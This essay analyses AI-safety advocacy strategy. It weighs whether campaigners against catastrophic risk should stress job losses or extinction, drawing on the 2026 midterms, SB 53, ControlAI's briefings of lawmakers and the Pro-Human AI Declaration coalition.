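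A bill's cost to employers may have mattered more to its chances than the fear behind it. Newsom signed SB 53, which requires a handful of rich companies to publish plans and report incidents, but vetoed bills that would have stopped many ordinary businesses from automating as they wished. The later laws on layoff notices also require only information. His choices therefore don't necessarily mean that he took catastrophe more seriously than jobs.

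Congress could still override some state laws, but only 16% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

### Jobs and AI in the 2026 midterms

Democrats introduced bills on AI and jobs in the weeks before the elections of 3 November 2026. Kelly introduced his in September, and Wyden followed 11 days before the vote, with Elizabeth Warren and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, among his co-sponsors. Wyden spoke of "the looming fear of AI job losses". The Democrats were in the minority and couldn't pass these bills without Republican votes, so the timing suggests that the bills were partly meant for voters.

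Democrats addressed catastrophic risks separately from job loss. In October, the most senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers.

While running for the US House, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, proposed an "AI Dividend" for Americans who lose their jobs to AI, as *House Candidate Unveils Plan to Pay Americans Who Face AI Job Displacement* reports. The money might come from government shares in AI companies or a modest tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Bores called the plan "a first step" in regulating AI more broadly.

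AI regulation divided the parties less sharply than other issues did. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump, and the share who expected no difference was highest for AI regulation, at 24%. Either party could still claim the issue. Republicans such as Hawley had been warning about AI and jobs for a year, and more than half of Republican voters told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

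Little evidence suggests that fear of AI taking jobs decided many votes. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that voters worried about losing jobs to AI but did not see it as imminent. In Echelon Insights' summer polls, only 4% named AI as one of their top two issues. A candidate could reach people who worried about work by talking about wages and prices without mentioning AI.

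## Should campaigners against catastrophic risk lead with jobs?

Campaigners against catastrophic risk have good reasons to talk about jobs as well as catastrophe, but weak reasons to talk about jobs instead. Worry about work can bring in allies who would never join a campaign about extinction. But most of the remedies it leads to, such as retraining, benefits and layoff reports, wouldn't make a dangerous AI system any safer, so campaigners who want safety rules would still have to ask for them openly.

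### The case for starting with jobs

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about everyday harms will raise AI's salience, which will create "policy demand" and lead governments to adopt structural measures against AI's risks. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that safety advocates may only get what they want by broadening their base. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that populist anger at AI companies had given these advocates an opening.

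Talking about jobs could plausibly raise AI's salience, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Searches for "AI regulation" rose after news of a teenager's suicide, not after the forecasts of job loss. ChinaTalk, a publication about technology and China, introduced a 2026 interview with the policy researcher Anton Leicht by saying that AI's salience felt very different from six months before. Its examples, which did not include layoffs, were "models on the loose", the free release of powerful models, and protests against data centres.

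Most Americans already tell pollsters that they want more regulation, but getting politicians to act on it is harder. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined nearly 1,800 policy questions over two decades and found that average citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect on US policy. Supporters of the jobs strategy reply that lobbyists do best on issues few voters follow, so making AI a bigger issue could weaken their influence. That may be right, but it would be equally true if data centres or chatbots made AI a bigger issue.

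The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that rules passed because of everyday harms would also reduce catastrophic risk. A technology founder who argues for the strategy on an online forum calls this "the least proven claim". The founder's main example is Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after seeing harmful posts on Instagram. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which has since grown to cover many other harms. But most of these are harms that online services do to their users, and the Act doesn't require anyone to test whether an AI system could escape human control.

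Jobs scored highest when Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages, but a campaign about children may be more likely to produce rules that are useful against catastrophe. A regulator that tests chatbots for their effect on suicidal teenagers has staff, access to the models and the power to delay a release, and could later test for other dangers. Layoff reports and retraining funds need no such regulator, and they add to a labour department's work without constraining AI laboratories.

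An article in a philosophy journal proposes a much more ambitious version of the strategy, in which mass displacement mobilises labour movements worldwide to press successfully for an international ban on the most advanced AI research. This would avoid the problem of overlap, because the unions would demand the ban itself, but the timing is a problem. Leicht predicts in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that AI's effects on work "will look normal before they look existential". Governments would probably respond to normal-looking job losses with the usual remedies. By the time the losses were large enough to unite the world's unions, companies might already have the systems that the ban was meant to prevent.

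### The case for saying "extinction"

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think it is a mistake to lead with more familiar problems. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that people are good at noticing when someone isn't being straightforward. If a campaigner privately fears extinction but talks about the water that data centres use, her arguments won't quite make sense, and listeners will decide that she is either confused or hiding something. Soares adds that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence, and that solving the familiar problems won't stop anyone from building it. He concedes that the issues overlap somewhat, and that pointing this out could win support.

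The charge of dishonesty is strong against people who hide their main concern, but weaker against people who care about both dangers and mention both. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, so they haven't hidden anything. But an opponent can now quote it to union members as evidence that safety groups see the members' jobs as a way to get attention for something else.

Soares illustrates his view with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he helps lead, he recalls advising the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include tougher rules. He says the bill required little more than annual safety reports, so politicians such as JD Vance saw AI regulation as a way for big companies to keep out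 competitors, since nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for an annual report. One of the drafters, a friend of his, thought instead that a slightly weaker bill might have passed.

Soares admitted in June 2025 that the veto was consistent with both theories. Three months later, the governor signed SB 53, a milder law on the same subject. The signing supports the theory Soares's friend held about what can pass. Soares could still reply that a law requiring companies to publish plans and report incidents won't prevent superintelligence.

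### Persuading politicians directly

People who prefer plain speech about extinction also argue that they don't need a mass movement if they can persuade the people in charge. MIRI's main attempt to do this in 2025 was its book, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reports that interviews with the two writers received millions of views. Public figures from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, endorsed the book. Soares remembers asking seven national security professionals for comments before publication, and five of them praised it strongly.

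Soares openly acknowledges that this evidence is selective. He and Yudkowsky emailed some celebrities without an introduction, and few replied. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment. Members of Congress praised the book in private, but as of June 2025 none would praise it publicly. In December, MIRI wrote that some members had credited the book with influencing their thinking, but that it remained to be seen how much action would follow.

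By mid-May 2025, the policy adviser of the British campaign group ControlAI had briefed more than 70 members of Britain's parliaments, and one in three had publicly backed a statement that mentions the risk of extinction (García Martínez, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*). MPs and their staff had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, the statement had more than 100 supporters from several parties (García Martínez, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*).

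These numbers suggest that supporters recruited one another. One-third of 70 is about 23, so at least 75 more people joined while ControlAI gave only about 70 more briefings. Some must have followed colleagues or joined long after their own briefing. García Martínez also says that support spread much faster after the first 40 or 50 names. This helps the campaign, but it makes the later signatures weaker evidence that the argument about extinction persuaded anyone.

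The statement was also fairly easy to sign. It reports that scientists and company heads have warned of extinction, and asks the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI. Some supporters have since gone further. In debates in December 2025, MPs called for a ban on superintelligence, and the House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January. In March, MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would give ministers last-resort powers over data centres and AI models.

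Concern about everyday harms helped even this campaign. García Martínez writes that sexualised deepfakes, fake images of real people, had made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate and want to know more about AI. ControlAI then talked to them about extinction. Those parliamentarians came to the subject roughly as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, but through deepfakes rather than jobs.

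A small study also suggests that a long discussion can persuade people of extinction risk in a way that a slogan can't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion about the MIRI book at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. But people who choose to attend such an event are unusual, as their starting estimate of 50% shows, and the researchers did not survey them again a month later.

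These results are compatible with the message tests, in which extinction did badly. Those tests gave people a short message, while ControlAI's briefings last about 45 minutes and leave time for objections. Extinction may therefore work as a subject for a meeting but not for a leaflet. Telling voters about jobs and legislators about extinction would be risky, however, because each group can find out what the other was told. García Martínez warns against changing the message to suit the audience, because people notice and stop trusting the messenger.

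### Workers' interests for their own sake

Labour groups can justify protecting workers without the threat of extinction, and have little reason to let anyone else decide what that protection is for. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants people to see AI as something that affects their "material lives". Safety campaigners receive similar advice about their messages, but the institute's two directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, have a different aim. They object to the power that AI gives technology companies and the people who run them, and believe that only pressure from below will change it. A safety campaign could use job losses to win mandatory testing and then stop, without reducing that power.

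Labour groups' demands show the difference. In a letter in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), unions and their allies wrote about discrimination, privacy and the imbalance of power between employers and workers, but didn't mention superintelligence or extinction. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* adds that many workers like tools that spare them repetitive tasks, and mainly resist employers who introduce AI without consulting them. Testing AI for biological weapons risks wouldn't help a nurse who wants a say in how her hospital uses AI, and a pause might not help her much either.

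Truthout (2026) reported in August that some unions saw AI as inevitable and a possible source of jobs, while others expected mostly job losses. Electricians and construction workers build data centres, so some unions may oppose a safety campaign for fewer data centres.

Safety groups could answer the charge that they are using workers by supporting them even when doing so does not advance the groups' safety goals. The Future of Life Institute did this in a small way when it signed the labour letter, which asked for none of the institute's own policies. But it signed only after the organisers had sent the letter to Congress, and signing took little effort. Paying for a union's campaign on workplace surveillance would be more convincing.

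### How the Statement on Superintelligence joined the two fears

The Future of Life Institute's best-known attempt to unite these groups was the *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025. Its central demand, which Fortune (2025) noted is only 30 words long, is for a ban on superintelligence and does not mention work. Jobs appear in the short introduction, which lists concerns beginning with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", continuing through lost freedom and dignity, and ending with "potential human extinction".

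The list works because the fear of losing jobs and the fear of losing control of AI share a cause. A superintelligent system could do nearly any office job and would be very hard to control if it had aims of its own, so people could sign for either reason.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the most prominent early signatories. They included Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck from the right, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, from the left. Evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry also signed. So did the economist Daron Acemoglu, although he doubts that AI will raise productivity much. Gizmodo reported that former members of Congress from both parties signed too. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, called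 this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

Like a pause, the ban would do little for people whose jobs are already at risk, and it is narrower than a pause. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets it as ruling out only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence.

The institute also overstated its poll results. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5% supported the unregulated development of AI. But the other 95% included everyone who wanted some regulation, and presumably people with no opinion. A more relevant figure from the same poll was the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

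### What followed the statement

No ban has followed, but a wider alliance has formed. From 26 to 28 January 2026, the institute brought about 90 people together in New Orleans, including union representatives, church leaders, progressives and Trump supporters. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that participants did not know who else was coming until they entered the room, and that the organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute released on 4 March.

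| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | March 2026 |
| Demands | One | 33 principles |
| Bans superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Yes | Yes |
| Work | "Economic obsolescence" | People replaced "in most jobs"; prosperity to be "shared broadly" |
| Mentions extinction | Yes | No |

The alliance kept the ban on superintelligence but dropped the word "extinction". The preamble instead warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions, then in most jobs. The phrase suits everyone in the alliance because union members can apply it to their jobs and safety campaigners to the human species. The safety campaigners chose this language themselves. *Keep The Future Human* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's agenda for New Orleans, credits the institute with writing the preamble.

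MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and ControlAI both signed the declaration. Their support is consistent with their advice to speak plainly, because the declaration states their goal openly. It suggests that they object more to campaigners hiding the goal than to campaigners giving other reasons for it.

Labour gave the declaration real but limited support. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed it. The AFL-CIO itself, America's largest federation of unions, did not, and Nguyen's article carries a correction on this point. The federation did sign the letter about protecting workers that spring, but so far it has not backed a ban on superintelligence. It may not have considered the declaration.

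Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, helped draft the declaration and had her own reasons for joining. She told Nguyen that the union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks" without knowing it. Her union could put only so much pressure on legislators by itself, but she expected them to be nervous about an alliance with other unions, churches and some conservatives. Weingarten was plainly using the safety groups too, which partly answers the charge that they are using labour.

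Social Change Lab had recommended something similar. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* describes the lab's idea of telling one story that joins separate grievances, from the Hollywood strikes of 2023 to insiders' warnings about extinction. But a shared story doesn't guarantee a movement. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting of about 75 New Yorkers organised by Humans First, a group that brings left and right together. One organiser, Jeremy Ornstein, told them that AI was "not a problem of the future". The declaration lists Ornstein under the Center for AI Safety, so safety professionals are still doing some of the organising.

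The institute has tried to reach more people with an advertising campaign of up to $8 million. Hardin (2026) says in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that the campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, the institute could not support candidates in the midterm elections, which limited how directly it could turn discontent into votes.

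### If mass unemployment doesn't come

A campaign that predicts mass unemployment will lose credibility if people keep their jobs, and opponents could then say that the same groups are exaggerating about loss of control. Nobody can show that a catastrophe isn't coming, but job forecasts have dates, so if unemployment is still 4% in 2030, everyone will know the forecast was wrong.

Even careful groups can misreport why companies cut jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* wrote that Amazon had cut 10% of its corporate workforce in layoffs "that the company attributes to AI", but Amazon's chief executive had denied that AI drove the October 2025 cuts. The newsletter did report the view that companies overstate AI's role in layoffs, but a campaigner who repeated only the claim about Amazon would be easy to embarrass.

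Campaigners can reduce the risk by describing what researchers have measured, such as weak hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI, rather than repeating executives' predictions. They may not need a collapse in employment. Leicht told ChinaTalk that even a small amount of unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics, particularly if junior office jobs no longer led to senior ones.

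### Money in place of rules

AI companies could also respond to worry about jobs by offering money. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish long policy memos about the economic shock they expect. A company would probably rather pay into a retraining fund than let a regulator block its next model. There is no evidence that either company has offered to fund retraining in exchange for avoiding such regulation, but a campaign that talked only about jobs would find it hard to refuse that offer, because it would have received what it asked for.

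American workers have seen a similar bargain before. At an event with Bernie Sanders, Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers, compared AI to NAFTA, the North American trade agreement of the 1990s (Miami Herald). Unions opposed NAFTA because they expected factories to move to Mexico, but Congress approved it, with a retraining programme for workers who lost their jobs because of it.

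Campaigners could put both demands in the same document, as the declaration does, but that helps only until legislators start negotiating and pass the parts that cost the least. García Martínez advises deciding beforehand which parts of a policy are essential and giving way on the rest. A safety group would treat the ban or the tests as essential, but not the retraining fund. A union might well choose the opposite, and the two would then have to decide whether either could accept a deal without the other.

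ChinaTalk reports that Leicht opposes having companies pay the government in shares, which he thinks would backfire, and that he would fund the transition with corporate income taxes rather than a tax on AI use. A general tax on profits would at least make the government's budget depend less on AI companies' sales.

### One party's cause

If one party adopts AI safety as an issue, the other may turn against it. Worry about jobs could easily push the issue towards the Democrats, who are closer to the unions and have proposed most of the bills to help displaced workers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) reports that in one week of March, Trump administration officials joined technology executives at one event to praise AI, while labour leaders met a handful of legislators at another to plan how to fight back.

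But jobs also divide Republicans. Leicht argues in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that AI's effects on work threaten the alliance between technology investors and the rest of the American right. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies has defended "the good of the American worker" in support of the declaration, and has urged conservatives to draw on unions' experience with new technology.

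The declaration held left and right together partly by leaving the economics vague. Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America can agree that companies should share AI's benefits broadly, because the principle doesn't specify who pays or how much. A bill would have to specify both, and they would probably disagree. But they have already agreed on a specific demand about superintelligence. Concern about jobs may have helped bring the two sides together, but their alliance could last longer on control of AI than on work.
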